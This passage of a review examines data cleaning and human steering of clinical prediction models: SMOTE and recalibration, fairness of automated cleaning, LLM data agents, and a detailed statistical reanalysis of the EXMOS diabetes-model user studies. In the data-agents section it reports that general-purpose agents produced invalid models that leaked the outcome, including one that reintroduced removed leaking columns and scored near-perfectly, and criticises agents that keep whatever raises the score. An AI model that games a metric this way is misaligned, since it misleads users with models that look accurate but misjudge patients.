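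Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, is less pessimistic about SMOTE. In tests with five public datasets and two tree-based models, SMOTE increased the calibration error (the average gap between predicted and observed risk) by just 0.009, and Liu thinks its gains in ranking patients usually outweigh this increase. Deleting patients did much more damage, raising the error from 0.008 to 0.395 in a dataset with 70 common cases for every rare one, largely because so few records remained. Recalibration, which adjusts the finished model's probabilities to observed outcomes, reduced the error by up to 66%. Liu writes that this eliminates the damage, which seems too strong because at least a third of the error remained. Andersen and colleagues cite simulations by Carriero and colleagues in which recalibration also did not fully repair the damage.

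The two studies disagree about whether SMOTE helps with ranking. Andersen and colleagues used more datasets, all of them clinical, and more types of model, so their result is the better guide for a tool like the Leuven prototype. They also point out that lowering the threshold for a positive prediction is a simpler way to find more of the patients with a disease. Chawla and colleagues reported that SMOTE combined with deletion could outperform changing the weight given to each type of error or the assumed frequency of each class, but they tested this with the algorithms available in 2002.

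A nurse using the automated screen would not see any of this damage, because the screen shows the model's accuracy but not whether the risks it predicts are correct.

### Who loses from automatic cleaning

Both faults in data and the errors that corrections introduce can be more common in some groups of people than in others. *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making* (Guha, Khan and colleagues, 2023) evaluated more than 26,000 models on five datasets, with and without automated cleaning, and compared the predictions for groups defined by sex, race or age. In most cases cleaning made no significant difference to accuracy or fairness. When it did affect fairness, it was more likely to worsen it than improve it.

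This could happen with patient records. If a clinic rarely measures insulin in its older patients, filling the gaps with the median gives most of them a value typical of younger women. If only a few patients are very old, an outlier test may remove them. In either case, a before-and-after chart of the whole table would show little difference, so the screen would need a separate chart for each group to reveal the problem.

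### Agents that prepare the data

The automated screen offers a fixed list of corrections. Language models can now write new ones, run them and examine the results. Developers call such systems data agents, a term that covers very different degrees of independence. *A Survey of Data Agents* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts them into six levels modelled on those for self-driving cars.

| Level | What the agent does | What the person does |
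|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | All the work |
| 1 | Answers requests, for example by suggesting a missing value | Carries out and checks each suggestion |
| 2 | Runs code and corrects its own mistakes within a set procedure | Designs the procedure |
| 3 | Designs and runs the whole procedure | Supervises |
| 4 | Looks for problems on its own initiative | Delegates |
| 5 | Invents new methods | Nothing |

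Zhu and colleagues found no system that had fully reached level 3. The closest mostly depended on tools and operations that people had defined in advance, or covered only some of the tasks. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Agents*, explain that independence is riskier here than in a chatbot because a mistake in preparing data can pass unnoticed into every later analysis, while a chatbot's mistake usually affects only one answer.

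*Towards Human-Guided, Data-Centric LLM Co-Pilots* (Saveliev, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes CliMB-DC, a system for people who know their data but cannot program. A coordinator agent plans the next few steps, checks how the last one went, and can return to an earlier version of the data if something has gone wrong. A worker agent writes and runs the code, with a toolkit that includes SMOTE, confident learning and a program for filling in missing values. The coordinator asks the user questions in ordinary language and changes the plan according to the answers. By the survey's definitions, CliMB-DC seems to fall between levels 2 and 3.

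In one case study, the data came from patients with primary biliary cholangitis, a liver disease, and had several rows for each patient. The worker tried to reduce the data to one row per patient but failed because it had guessed the name of the column that identified patients. The coordinator asked the expert, who supplied the name. Later it planned to delete rows with missing values, found that this would remove 69% of the rows, and filled in the missing values instead.

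The most dangerous fault in these data was leakage, which occurs when a column reveals the answer, such as a patient's cause of death, which is not known when a doctor needs the prediction. Saveliev and colleagues compared CliMB-DC with two general-purpose agents, Data Interpreter and OpenHands, and with a version of CliMB-DC that had the tools but no coordinator. The scores below are C-indices, which measure how well a model ranks patients by how soon an event will happen to them (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). "Invalid" means that the model used leaked information or had another basic flaw.

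| System | Liver disease | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Data Interpreter | 0.789, invalid | 0.625, invalid |
| OpenHands | 0.468, invalid | no usable score |
| CliMB-DC without coordinator | 0.914, invalid | 0.871, invalid |
| CliMB-DC | 0.953, valid | 0.848, valid |

For lung cancer, the invalid model produced without the coordinator scored higher than the valid one. In another test, the researchers removed the leaking columns for Data Interpreter, but the leak came back in one of five runs, which scored 0.995. These results are a serious objection to agents that clean data by trial and error and keep whatever raises the model's score, which Zhu and colleagues describe as a more advanced form of feedback.

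CliMB-DC's advantage comes partly from the person answering its questions. When the researchers removed the leaking columns beforehand, Data Interpreter and a version of CliMB-DC with neither coordinator nor tools each produced valid lung cancer models in four of five runs. Still, CliMB-DC raised the issue itself, which matters for users who have never heard of leakage. Language models have become much more capable since the study's release in January 2025, so the other agents' failures are weak evidence of what current agents would miss.

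A third case study, on deaths from prostate cancer, used American and British data. CliMB-DC offered to remove patients whose outcomes were ambiguous or hard for the model to predict, and the expert agreed to remove 80% of them. Accuracy rose only from 69.2% to 70.0%, and some of the patients removed may have had a rare form of the disease. Saveliev and colleagues warn that removing extreme laboratory values or "correcting" suspicious labels without medical knowledge can erase such patients.

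Medical knowledge does not guarantee a good answer either. In the published record of the liver disease study, CliMB-DC flagged three columns as possible leakage and asked the expert about them. The expert told it to remove one and keep the other two. One of the kept columns recorded whether the patient was alive, and Saveliev and colleagues use that column elsewhere in the paper as an example of leakage. The other became the most important variable in the final model, which had a C-index of 0.988. The expert's answer may have left leakage in the data.

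## What do non-experts need to see before they edit data?

A nurse has to judge from the screen what is wrong with the data and whether it matters before she moves a slider or accepts an algorithm's correction. The most direct evidence on which displays help comes from the EXMOS study, in which Bhattacharya and colleagues showed healthcare workers different explanations of the same diabetes model and compared how well the workers improved it.

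### Five displays

All five displays in EXMOS are global, meaning they describe the whole dataset or the whole model, not the prediction for one patient.

| Display | Type | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Key insights | Data-centric | The percentage of extreme or biased values in each variable |
| Data distributions | Data-centric | A chart of each variable's values, with the average and possible anomalies |
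| Data quality | Data-centric | The combined score for faults in the data |
| Top decision rules | Model-centric | Short rules for predicting that a patient is or isn't diabetic |
| Important risk factors | Model-centric | A ranking of the variables, which separates those a patient can change, such as weight, from those she can't, such as age |

The decision rules come from a surrogate, a simple model that imitates a complicated one. A random forest can contain hundreds of trees, too many to read, so the software produces a few short rules that approximate its behaviour.

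The ranking uses a method called SHAP, which divides each prediction among the variables:

$$f(x_i) = \phi_0 + \sum_j \phi_{ij}$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is the predicted risk for patient $i$, $\phi_0$ is the average prediction, and $\phi_{ij}$ is the contribution of variable $j$. Suppose the average prediction is 35% and one patient's is 60%. Her glucose might add 20 percentage points and her body mass index 8, while her age subtracts 3. The importance of a variable is the average size of its contributions over all $n$ patients, whether they raise or lower the risk:

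$$I_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\phi_{ij}|$$

The researchers built three dashboards from these displays. The data-centric dashboard had the first three, the model-centric dashboard had the other two, and the hybrid dashboard had all five. All three dashboards also showed the model's accuracy.

### Fifteen minutes with the diabetes model

Bhattacharya and colleagues recruited 92 volunteers through the health science faculty of the University of Maribor in Slovenia and randomly assigned each to one dashboard. They excluded 22 who left questions unanswered or did not finish the task. The remaining 70 had helped care for diabetic patients as nurses, paramedics, healthcare assistants or trainees.

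After some tutorial videos and time to explore, each participant had 15 minutes to raise the model's accuracy as far as possible. The model, a random forest, started at 80% on the test set. Participants could edit the data as often as they liked, by hand or with automated corrections. The researchers asked them to return to their most accurate version before finishing, so each person's result is their best attempt.

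| | Data-centric | Model-centric | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who raised the accuracy | 59.25% | 40% | 88.8% |
| Effectiveness of manual edits | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| Effectiveness of automated edits | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| Efficiency of manual edits | 17.72 | 42.23 | 15.28 |
| Efficiency of automated edits | 61.58 | 62.25 | 33.08 |

Effectiveness is the share of attempts that succeeded, meaning they raised accuracy above the original 80%. Efficiency is the total time users' mouse pointers spent over the editing screen, divided by the number of successful attempts, so lower is better.

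Hybrid users did best on every measure. All three groups also did better with manual corrections than with automated ones, but people chose which method to try, so this is not a fair comparison. The same team later compared the two methods in a randomised experiment.

The efficiency figures are hard to believe. Data-centric users kept their pointers over the manual screen for an average of 635 seconds. At 17.72 seconds per success, that would mean about 36 successful attempts per user, but the average user made only 26 clicks there. In every group, the average times for the two editing screens also add up to more than the 15 minutes allowed for the task.

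Hybrid users reported a significantly higher workload on the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire about burdens such as mental demand, effort and frustration. Understanding and trust did not differ significantly between the groups, so Bhattacharya and colleagues infer that the extra workload harmed neither. *Lessons Learned from EXMOS User Studies* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues, 2023), an earlier summary, makes the stronger claim that the hybrid version was the most effective at fostering trust and improving understanding, but the questionnaire results do not support this.

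They don't show that the dashboards were equally good in these respects, either. The researchers wanted at least 17 people per group, which they calculated would give an 85% chance of detecting a medium effect of 0.3. If 0.3 means Cohen's f, the usual measure for comparing several groups, they would have needed about 40 per group. The test of understanding was also rather easy. Most of its eight questions checked whether users could read the screen, for instance whether they knew that 82% accuracy means about 820 correct predictions for 1,000 patients. In one question, users had to say which variable they would remove to improve accuracy, but they never had to predict what a particular edit would do to the model.

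### A group of 25 or 27

Two of the three percentages of successful users do not fit the group sizes that Bhattacharya and colleagues list: 25 data-centric, 27 model-centric and 18 hybrid users. The hybrid figure, 88.9%, matches 16 of 18. But neither 59.25% of the 25 data-centric users nor 40% of the 27 model-centric users is a whole number of people. Each percentage fits the other group's size instead, since 16 of 27 is 59.26% and 10 of 25 is 40%.

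The paper must have swapped the two groups' labels somewhere. If the mistake is in the list of group sizes, data-centric users did better than model-centric users, as the paper concludes. If it is in the percentages, they did worse.

A second discrepancy suggests that this is more than a single typing error. The largest difference in workload has a Mann-Whitney U of 96 and a p-value of 0.0007. (U counts how often members of one group score higher than members of another.) The text reports this result for hybrid and data-centric users, but a table reports it for hybrid and model-centric users. A U of 96 gives a p-value of 0.0007 if the group compared with hybrid users has 27 members, and about 0.0015 if it has 25. So the group of 27 seems to be the data-centric users in the text and the model-centric users in the tables.

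Other accounts of the study don't settle the matter. Bhattacharya and colleagues write in the technical report that data-centric users slightly outperformed model-centric users, but they give no counts. Their 2024 description of the system refers readers to the conference paper.

Which label is right matters little, because the difference in accuracy between these two groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.102), and the hybrid group's lead over the two combined is the same either way. Sixteen of the 18 hybrid users raised the accuracy, compared with 26 of the other 52 (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.005).

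The hybrid group's lead over the data-centric group is less certain. The paper reports a U of 142.5 and a p-value of 0.004, but with groups of these sizes, that U corresponds to a p-value between about 0.02 and 0.04. This is above the threshold of 0.0167 that the researchers set to correct for multiple comparisons. A misplaced decimal point might explain the reported 0.004. The evidence that seeing both kinds of explanation is better than seeing only data-centric ones is therefore fairly weak.

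### Who dropped out, and what everyone could see

The small size of the hybrid group is another reason for caution. Randomly assigning 92 people to three groups would usually put about 31 in each. If it did here, the hybrid group lost about 13 people, while the others lost only about four and six. People may have given up because five displays were too much for them, leaving the more able or more patient users in the hybrid group. If all 13 would have failed, counting them would lower the group's success rate from 89% to 52%. The unequal sizes could also be due to chance in the random assignment, but dropout is plausible because the workload was high.

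The study also lacked a group with no explanations. Everyone saw the new accuracy after each retraining, so a user could ignore the explanations and work by trial and error. Half of the people with only one kind of explanation succeeded, and perhaps as many would have succeeded with none.

The model-centric users also saw information about the data, because the editing screens showed all users the variables' distributions and the faults the software had found. The experiment therefore tests the effect of putting more information about the data on the dashboard. A model-centric group that never saw the data might have done even worse.

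Finally, all the participants came from one institution, 63 of the 70 were under 30, and only four had worked in healthcare for more than ten years. Nurses with decades of experience might read the charts better or worse than these participants did.

### Why a ranking is hard to act on

The researchers also interviewed 30 other people from the same faculty, ten for each dashboard. Each person saw a demonstration, explored the system for five minutes, and then talked about it. The table lists the main themes about what people want to see.

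| Theme | Participants (of 30) |
|---|---|
| Openness about faults in the data helps understanding and trust | 19 |
| Global model-centric explanations alone are insufficient and hard to act on | 16 |
| Data-centric explanations make it easier to understand what changed after an edit | 14 |
| Details of the faults are crucial for medical researchers but less relevant for healthcare workers | 13 |
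| Explanations for individual patients would make the global ones more useful | 11 |
| Information about how the data were collected increases trust | 7 |
| A group should discuss or approve edits | 4 |
| Decision-makers need to know about the faults | 4 |
| The display should start simply and add detail gradually | 3 |
| Users need a history of edits and a way to undo them | 3 |

The interviewers raised some of these subjects themselves, asking, for example, whether information about data faults was useful and how it might affect healthcare workers' trust. So not all of the 19 people under the first theme brought it up spontaneously. The complaint about model-centric explanations is more striking, since only 20 of the 30 people had a dashboard that included such explanations.

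Participants generally relied on their medical knowledge, not the algorithm's ranking, to decide which variables matter. A nurse who already knows that glucose is the best indicator of diabetes learns little from seeing it at the top of the ranking. One participant saw the accuracy rise and the explanations change after an edit, but said, "I don't understand why the accuracy is higher". Another wanted to know which risk factors to target to reduce a patient's risk, which is a sensible request from a nurse but concerns treating patients, not editing data. The theme "hard to act on" mixes these two complaints, though better advice for patients wouldn't help someone repair a table.

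A more basic limitation for editing is that the ranking shows how much the model relies on a variable, but not whether the values are correct or whether the model would improve without it. Insulin may rank low because it is a weak predictor of diabetes, or because almost half of its values are false zeros. In the first case, dropping the column does no harm, but in the second, it might be worth getting the missing measurements.

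The data-centric displays, by contrast, can reveal faults in a variable but don't show whether the model uses that variable enough for the faults to matter. A chart of the insulin values makes the many zeros obvious, and one participant who noticed such zeros concluded that "it's not the patients, but instead, there's something wrong in the system". A person who sees both kinds of display can start with the variables that are both faulty and influential.

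This seems a sufficient reason to expect the hybrid dashboard to help. Bhattacharya and colleagues appeal to a more general argument, the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no learning algorithm is best for every problem. They conjecture that something similar holds for explanations. That may well be true, but the theorem is about algorithms and doesn't support any particular pair of displays.

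Six of the ten interviewees who had the model-centric dashboard were wary of manual edits because they feared a wrong choice would make the predictions worse. Some suggested that nurses should choose the limits as a group, or that individuals should propose edits for a panel of nurses and doctors to approve. Bhattacharya and colleagues adopted the second idea in their design guidelines. Panel approval could prevent some careless deletions, but a panel that sees only a ranking of variables will have the same trouble as an individual.

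The guidelines also recommend moving details of data faults to a secondary screen, because healthcare workers don't need them. Ten people supported both the theme that openness about faults is important and the theme that the details matter less to healthcare workers, so they apparently wanted the system to disclose faults without showing everyone every detail. That is reasonable for a nurse who only uses the predictions, but a nurse who edits the training data is doing part of the researcher's job and should see the faults on the main screen.

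### Where the data came from

Seven interviewees asked how the data came to be, but none of the five displays explains this. Users could have learned from such an explanation that the impossible zeros in the Pima data stand for missing measurements.

In *Data-Centric Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2021) included the data's origin in the explanation. They turned datasheets, a standard form of documentation that dataset creators write for machine-learning specialists, into questions and answers for ordinary users. The questions fell into five categories: how people collected and labelled the data, whom the data describe, what uses the creators recommend, what problems they know of, and general information. After interviewing 17 people, they removed the questions about the dataset's creators, funding and maintenance, which participants understood but did not find useful.

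In a second study, 27 people read such explanations for four imaginary systems. The explanations for the systems that recommended bail decisions and recognised facial expressions showed small, unbalanced samples and known problems. Those for university admissions and speaker recognition described fairly balanced data. On a scale from 6 to 42, median trust was 26.5 for the systems with poor data and 31 for the others. Fairness ratings were also lower for the systems with poor data.

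This result is encouraging, because good explanations of bad data should reduce trust. One participant said he would have been more confident in a system if he had not learned that online workers had processed its data. But the same two systems always had the poor data. Some people may distrust a computer that recommends bail regardless of its training data, and the study can't separate that distrust from the effect of the explanations.

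Eighteen of the 27 participants named the demographic information as the most influential part. Many used it to look for groups with few records, and several wanted to know the sample size. Four of the nine participants with machine-learning experience thought the explanations would be more useful to people like themselves. Participants without that experience had little trouble following the explanations, apart from one who found the English somewhat difficult. Specialists may well underestimate what non-experts can follow, but people sometimes say they understand an explanation when they don't, and Anik and Bunt did not test whether participants understood.

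Six participants found that information about the data was not enough to judge whether a system was fair. Three of them, all with machine-learning experience, wanted to know which factors influenced the system's decisions. This is consistent with the argument for explaining both the data and the decisions, but the participants only read about imaginary systems and did not edit any data.

Anik and Bunt also did not include a group without explanations. They cited earlier studies in which people had responded well to explanations. Bhattacharya and colleagues cited Anik and Bunt when they made the same choice for EXMOS. So neither study can show that explanations are better than none.

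### How much to show at once

To reduce the burden on hybrid users, Bhattacharya and colleagues recommend showing a simple summary first and details on further screens, which designers call progressive disclosure. The idea came from a few of their interviewees, and the researchers did not test it.

In an experiment by Narayanan and colleagues with 100 participants, longer explanations slowed people down and made them less satisfied. The survey *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites this result.

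*Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2026) tested the amount of detail and progressive disclosure with 32 people. Detailed explanations took more mental effort, but they also increased perceived understanding, trust and fairness, and participants preferred them. Progressive disclosure did not effectively reduce the effort, although people felt they learned more with it. This counts against the EXMOS recommendation, at least as a way to lower workload. Hiding details behind a click may not save work if the user needs to open them all anyway.

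Showing people more information about the data can also do harm. Anik and Bunt called for research on this in their position paper, *Understanding and Mitigating the Negative Consequences of Training Dataset Explanations* (2023). For instance, a display that marks values as extreme could encourage a nurse to delete the records of patients who are merely unusual.

Another approach is to let users ask for what they need. According to the same survey, Lakkaraju and colleagues found in 2022 that non-experts disliked fixed explanations and preferred a conversation with the system. They wanted to ask their own questions, know whether an explanation was correct, and see explanations for subgroups of the data. Bhattacharya and colleagues expect that a conversational version of EXMOS would be less demanding than the manual screen, and language models have made such a version much easier to build.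 Information about subgroups is especially relevant to editing. A nurse about to exclude everyone with a very high insulin level could ask how many of those patients are over 60, and how many patients over 60 would be left.

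## Do experts improve a model more by hand or with automated corrections?

A nurse who finds a fault on the dashboard can fix it herself or let an algorithm do it. Users in the EXMOS study succeeded more often by hand, but they chose their own method, so the more capable people may have preferred to work by hand. To rule this out, Bhattacharya and colleagues ran a randomised experiment, published in 2025, in which each person could use only one method.

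### Ten minutes with one screen

The researchers recruited 74 healthcare workers through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and randomly assigned 37 to each method. Some participants were still in training, and 60 of the 74 were under 30. The study took 40 minutes on average and paid $15 an hour.

Both groups saw the same dashboard, which had all five displays from EXMOS, and steered the same model. The model was built with LightGBM, an algorithm that adds decision trees one at a time, each meant to reduce the errors of the trees before it. The training data were again the Pima records. Each session had four parts.

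1. The participant watched tutorial videos about the model, the dashboard and the editing screen for her group.
2. She answered a first set of questions. Some tested her objective understanding, for example whether she could tell which variables drive the predictions. Two standard questionnaires measured how well she felt she understood the system and how far she trusted it.
3. She had ten minutes to make the model as accurate as possible.
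4. She answered the same questions again, along with some open ones about her experience.

The manual group did better, with 84% of its users raising the model's accuracy above its starting value, compared with 67% of the automated group. Average effectiveness (the share of successful attempts) was 0.71 for manual steering and 0.51 for automated steering. Manual users clicked much more, but they did not retrain the model significantly more often or keep their mouse pointers over the screen significantly longer.

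Bhattacharya (2024) wrote in *Towards Directive Explanations*, an early summary of his doctoral research, that participants could significantly improve the model with manual edits "instead of the automated method". Two thirds of the participants who used the automated method also improved the model, although his wording makes it sound as if automation had failed.

### Recomputing the results

Bhattacharya and colleagues compared the groups with the Mann-Whitney test. It pairs every manual user with every automated user, which makes 37 × 37 = 1,369 pairs, and counts the pairs in which the manual user has the higher score. A tie counts as half. This count is U. If the method made no difference, U should be close to half the number of pairs. Shier (2004), in *The Mann-Whitney U Test*, gives the formulas for the expected value and the standard deviation:

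$$\mu_U = \frac{n_1 n_2}{2} = 684.5 \qquad \sigma_U = \sqrt{\frac{n_1 n_2 (n_1 + n_2 + 1)}{12}} = 92.5$$

For accuracy, U was 1054. This is 369.5 above the expected value, or four standard deviations, which would happen by chance less than once in ten thousand experiments. Readers can check the other results the same way. The formula is an approximation, but UCLA's *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test* puts its error at no more than 0.001 when both groups have more than 20 members, which is too small to change the conclusions below.

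| Measure | U | Manual user higher | Reported p | Recomputed p, two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after steering | 1054 | 77% of pairs | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Effectiveness | 918 | 67% | 0.005 | 0.012 |
| Clicks | 1073 | 78% | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Pointer time | 706 | 52% | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| Retraining attempts | 734 | 54% | 0.296 | 0.59 |
| Pointer time per success (efficiency) | 480 | 35% | 0.27 | 0.027 |
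| Change in trust | 672 | 49% | 0.896 | 0.89 |
| Change in perceived understandability | 263 | 19% | 0.09 | below 0.001 |
| Change in objective understanding | 646.5 | 47% | 0.68 | 0.68 |

Three of the reported p-values (effectiveness, pointer time and retraining attempts) are about half what they should be. They seem to come from one-sided tests, which only check whether one particular group scored higher, while the values for trust and objective understanding are two-sided. Mixing the two is hard to justify, but here it doesn't change which results pass the usual threshold of 0.05.

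The efficiency result is harder to interpret. With 37 people in each group, a U of 480 would be significant and would mean that manual users needed less time per success. However, efficiency is undefined for anyone who had no success. If the researchers left out the people who never beat the starting model, about 31 manual and 25 automated users remained. That gives only 775 pairs of manual and automated users, and 480 is 62% of them, so manual users would have needed more time, though not significantly (p ≈ 0.13). The reported finding of no significant difference may therefore be right, but these figures don't show which method was more efficient.

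The reported U of 263 for perceived understandability can't be right. With two groups of 37, it is more than four standard deviations below the expected value. It would be the largest difference in the study, with automated users gaining more in 81% of pairings with manual users. The same number appears a few lines later, with a p-value of 0.093, as the result of a different test on objective understanding, so someone probably copied it into the wrong place. The true U is unknown, but Bhattacharya and colleagues report that perceived understandability rose more in the automated group, by about 5%, and that this rise was not itself significant (p = 0.103).

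Making nine comparisons also raises the chance of a false positive, a problem that *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) describes. The simplest remedy is to divide the significance threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.0056. The results for accuracy and clicks pass easily, but the one for effectiveness does not. Bhattacharya's early summary lists further measures that are absent from the 2025 paper, including usability and satisfaction with the explanations. Even if the team tested all of these, the accuracy result would hold, since it would pass a correction for hundreds of tests.

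### Larger gains, not clearly more frequent ones

The most quotable result, 84% against 67%, is not a statistically significant difference (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.17). The percentages correspond to 31 and 25 people out of 37, a gap of 16 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to 35. A study would need nearly 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

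The accuracy scores can differ so clearly because they also reflect how much each person improved the model. The 31 manual users who improved it all beat the 12 automated users who did not, which accounts for 372 of the 1,054 pairs that manual users won. Pairs in which neither user improved the model can add at most 72, so at least 610 must come from the 775 pairs in which both did. In those 775 pairs, the manual user reached the higher accuracy roughly 80% to 90% of the time. The main advantage of manual steering was that it improved the model more when it succeeded. The size of that advantage in percentage points is less clear, because Bhattacharya and colleagues plot the final scores but do not give the starting accuracy or the averages in the text.

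The difference between the editing screens may be enough to explain why the manual group improved the model more. The manual screen's eight switches allow 255 different selections of variables, not counting the sliders. If the automated screen offered the same six corrections as EXMOS did, its users could choose among only 63 combinations, or about 31 without the correction for skew, which hardly affects decision trees. Both groups retrained the model about equally often, but people with many more edits to choose from will tend to find a better one, with or without medical knowledge.

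A program could have trained the model on all 63 combinations within minutes, which would have shown the highest accuracy an automated user could reach. If that was well above what most users got, the healthcare workers chose badly. Otherwise, they had nothing better to choose, and the experiment mostly measured the quality of the algorithms. Using accuracy as the measure could also have favoured the manual group, because some of the automated corrections may have lowered accuracy while making the model more useful, as adding synthetic diabetic patients can.

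The experiment also didn't include people without medical training, or a program that moved the sliders at random, so manual users may have succeeded by trial and error. Bhattacharya and colleagues wrote in their 2024 description of the system that people with more domain experience were more confident and effective with manual steering, which would be good evidence that medical knowledge helps if true. But the 2025 paper contains no figures on this, and only 11 of the 37 manual users had more than five years of experience in healthcare.

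People using the study's manual screen reached higher accuracy in ten minutes than people using its automated one, working with a small table whose faults were easy to see. EXMOS points the same way, with a different type of model and participants recruited differently, so the result is probably not due to chance. But control itself may not have been the cause, because the two screens also offered different kinds of edit. To isolate the effect of control, the researchers would have had to offer both groups the same edits and let only one group decide the details. Bhattacharya and colleagues limit their conclusions to models that classify records in a table, and call for tests on larger datasets.

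### Trust and understanding

Trust rose slightly in both groups, but not significantly in either (p = 0.79 for manual users and 0.40 for automated users). The change also did not differ significantly between the groups. Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that the level of control does not significantly affect trust. They go further in their abstract, describing manual steering as improving the model "while maintaining trust and system understandability".

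A non-significant result is weak evidence that there is no effect. As Makin and Orban de Xivry point out, the study may have been too small to find one. In this study, a manual user's trust rose more than an automated user's in 49% of pairs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 62%. A large effect is therefore unlikely, but a modest one in either direction is possible. A link between trust and success can't be ruled out either. The correlation between a user's final accuracy and her trust was 0.21 in the manual group and 0.05 in the automated one. Neither is significant, because with 37 people a correlation has to reach about 0.33.

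Objective understanding rose significantly in the manual group (p = 0.019) but not in the automated group (p = 0.093). A direct comparison found no significant difference between the groups (p = 0.68), and the manual user improved more in only 47% of pairs. Inferring from the separate tests that people learn more by editing the data themselves would be another of the mistakes on Makin and Orban de Xivry's list, because two groups can improve by almost the same amount and still fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold. Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that the groups had similar levels of understanding.

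These two p-values also need correcting. The automated group's p-value looks one-sided, and a two-sided test gives at least 0.18. The manual group's two-sided value is between about 0.015 and 0.04, depending on how many people had the same score both times. The manual group's rise is still significant on its own, though part of it may come from answering the same questions twice.

A flaw in the study design makes all these changes hard to interpret. Participants already had full access to the dashboard and their editing screen, to help them answer, when they took the first set of questions. Someone who learned a lot by exploring the sliders at that stage would have started with a high score and had little left to gain, so the measured changes may miss much of what each method taught. Because participants were randomly assigned, comparing the groups' final scores would have been a simpler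 test, and it would have included the screens' effect from the moment participants first saw them.

People were more positive in their open answers than in the questionnaires. Most manual users said they gained trust by making their own adjustments, and one reported understanding the predictions better after "playing around with the configurations". But others worried about damaging the data, and one of them wrote that "there is too much risk involved when dealing with medical data directly".

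That fear is reasonable in someone who has learned at work never to alter a patient's record casually. Some of it might disappear if the screen showed clearly that she is editing a copy used for training, not the patient's file. The rest is justified, because a careless edit can still produce a model that misjudges patients.

People in both groups also trusted the system more when the data quality score went up. One participant wrote that with a lower score, "I'll be more sceptical and rely on my own judgment." This is reasonable if the score is informative, but a score that rises only because of a correction for skew is no reason to trust the system more.

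### The case for combining the methods

Bhattacharya and colleagues recommend a system that offers both manual and automated steering. They argue that healthcare workers differ in how much control they want, that manual edits let them apply what they know, and that automation can reduce human error and save work. They did not test such a system because they set out to compare the two methods.

Their results only modestly support using automation in the hybrid approach. Automation reduced clicks but did not significantly reduce time, and its users ended with less accurate models. The study did not count human errors, so it can't show that automation prevents them.

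A better argument is that neither screen let experts combine their knowledge with automated corrections. Suppose a program shows that 374 patients have an insulin level of zero. The nurse knows this is impossible and tells the program to treat the zeros as missing. The program then trains one model without the insulin column and another with the gaps filled, and she compares the results. In the experiment, manual users could not correct a value, and automated users could not tell the software what a zero meant.

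Combining the methods also creates new sources of error. If the nurse first excludes most of the older patients and then asks for synthetic records, the algorithm will generate records of older patients from the few who remain. If she adds the synthetic records first, the charts she uses to set her limits will include synthetic patients. A hybrid system would have to control the order of the edits, or at least show which records are real.

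Bhattacharya and colleagues want safeguards around any such system. They repeat the calls from the EXMOS interviews for group decisions and a history of edits, and add that AI specialists should take part to catch unintended effects. They also warn that letting users edit training data could make a system easier to manipulate, so a history of edits would help against deliberate misuse as well as mistakes.

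EXMOS comes closest to testing a combination of manual and automated steering, because its users could switch between the two. With the full dashboard, 16 of 18 EXMOS users (89%) improved the model, compared with 31 of 37 people (84%) who had only manual steering in the later study. The difference is far too small to draw a conclusion from, and the studies had different participants, models and time limits, but the results show no sign of a large benefit from having both methods.

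A proper test would add a third group with access to both methods. If having both raised the share of successful users from 84% to 92%, the researchers would need about 250 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could use fewer people if they compared accuracy scores instead of success rates, provided that a higher score means a better model.

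## Does a higher accuracy score after an edit mean a better model?

Both steering experiments measured success by accuracy on the test set, and participants saw this score while they worked. In EXMOS, they also returned to their highest-scoring version at the end, so the same test patients' data was used both to help choose each participant's final model and to evaluate it.

### Five tries at a coin toss

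Suppose an edit changes a few predictions without making the model better or worse, so the score is as likely to rise as to fall. If a user tries five independent edits of this kind, the chance that at least one raises the score is 1 − 1/2⁵, or about 97%.

That figure is slightly too high for a real session, because the dashboard compares every new score with the same original score. If the original model scored well by luck on its test patients, all five edits are less likely to beat it. When the original and the five edited models are equally good and their scores differ only by luck, each has a one in six chance of scoring highest. At least one edit therefore beats the original five times out of six, or about 83% of the time.

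In the 74-person study, 84% of manual users and 67% of automated users raised the score. We can't tell from these percentages alone whether anyone made a better model. Luck may not explain the rises either, because careless edits often do real damage, which would make chance rises less common than in the example.

Effectiveness, the share of attempts that succeeded, has a similar weakness. The automated group's 0.51 is about what coin tosses would give. The manual group's 0.71 is higher, but a user's attempts are not independent. If a user finds a lucky setting for age and keeps it while adjusting other sliders, she may beat the original score repeatedly, and each attempt that does counts as a success.

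The size of the test set determines how large a lucky gain can be. The main text of the two papers does not give it, so assume that the researchers held back a fifth of the Pima records, which is 154 patients. When two models disagree about whether a patient will develop diabetes, exactly one of them is right. If the models are equally good, each disagreement is a coin toss, and the typical difference in accuracy (its standard deviation) is

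$$\frac{\sqrt{d}}{n} = \frac{\sqrt{15}}{154} \approx 0.025$$

where $n$ is the number of test patients and $d$ the number on whom the models disagree, here 15. So two equally good models will typically differ by about 2.5 percentage points. About 15% of the time, the edited model will win at least ten of the 15 disagreements and appear at least 3.2 points better. If a user makes five such edits and keeps the best, her average gain will be nearly 3 points, all of it luck.

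The more predictions an edit changes, the more luck can affect the accuracy score. With 60 disagreements instead of 15, the typical difference due to luck doubles to 5 points. In the comparison between manual and automated steering, both groups retrained the model about equally often, so the number of tries can't explain why manual users reached higher scores. But their sliders could remove large groups of patients, so their models may have differed more from the original. If so, luck contributed more to their best scores.

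Before the EXMOS study, Bhattacharya and colleagues tried logistic regression, neural networks and several other methods, including tools that search for a good model automatically. They chose the random forest because it gave better and more general predictions. If they used the test score to choose it, the starting score of 80% was probably also a little high by chance, which would have made it harder for participants to beat.

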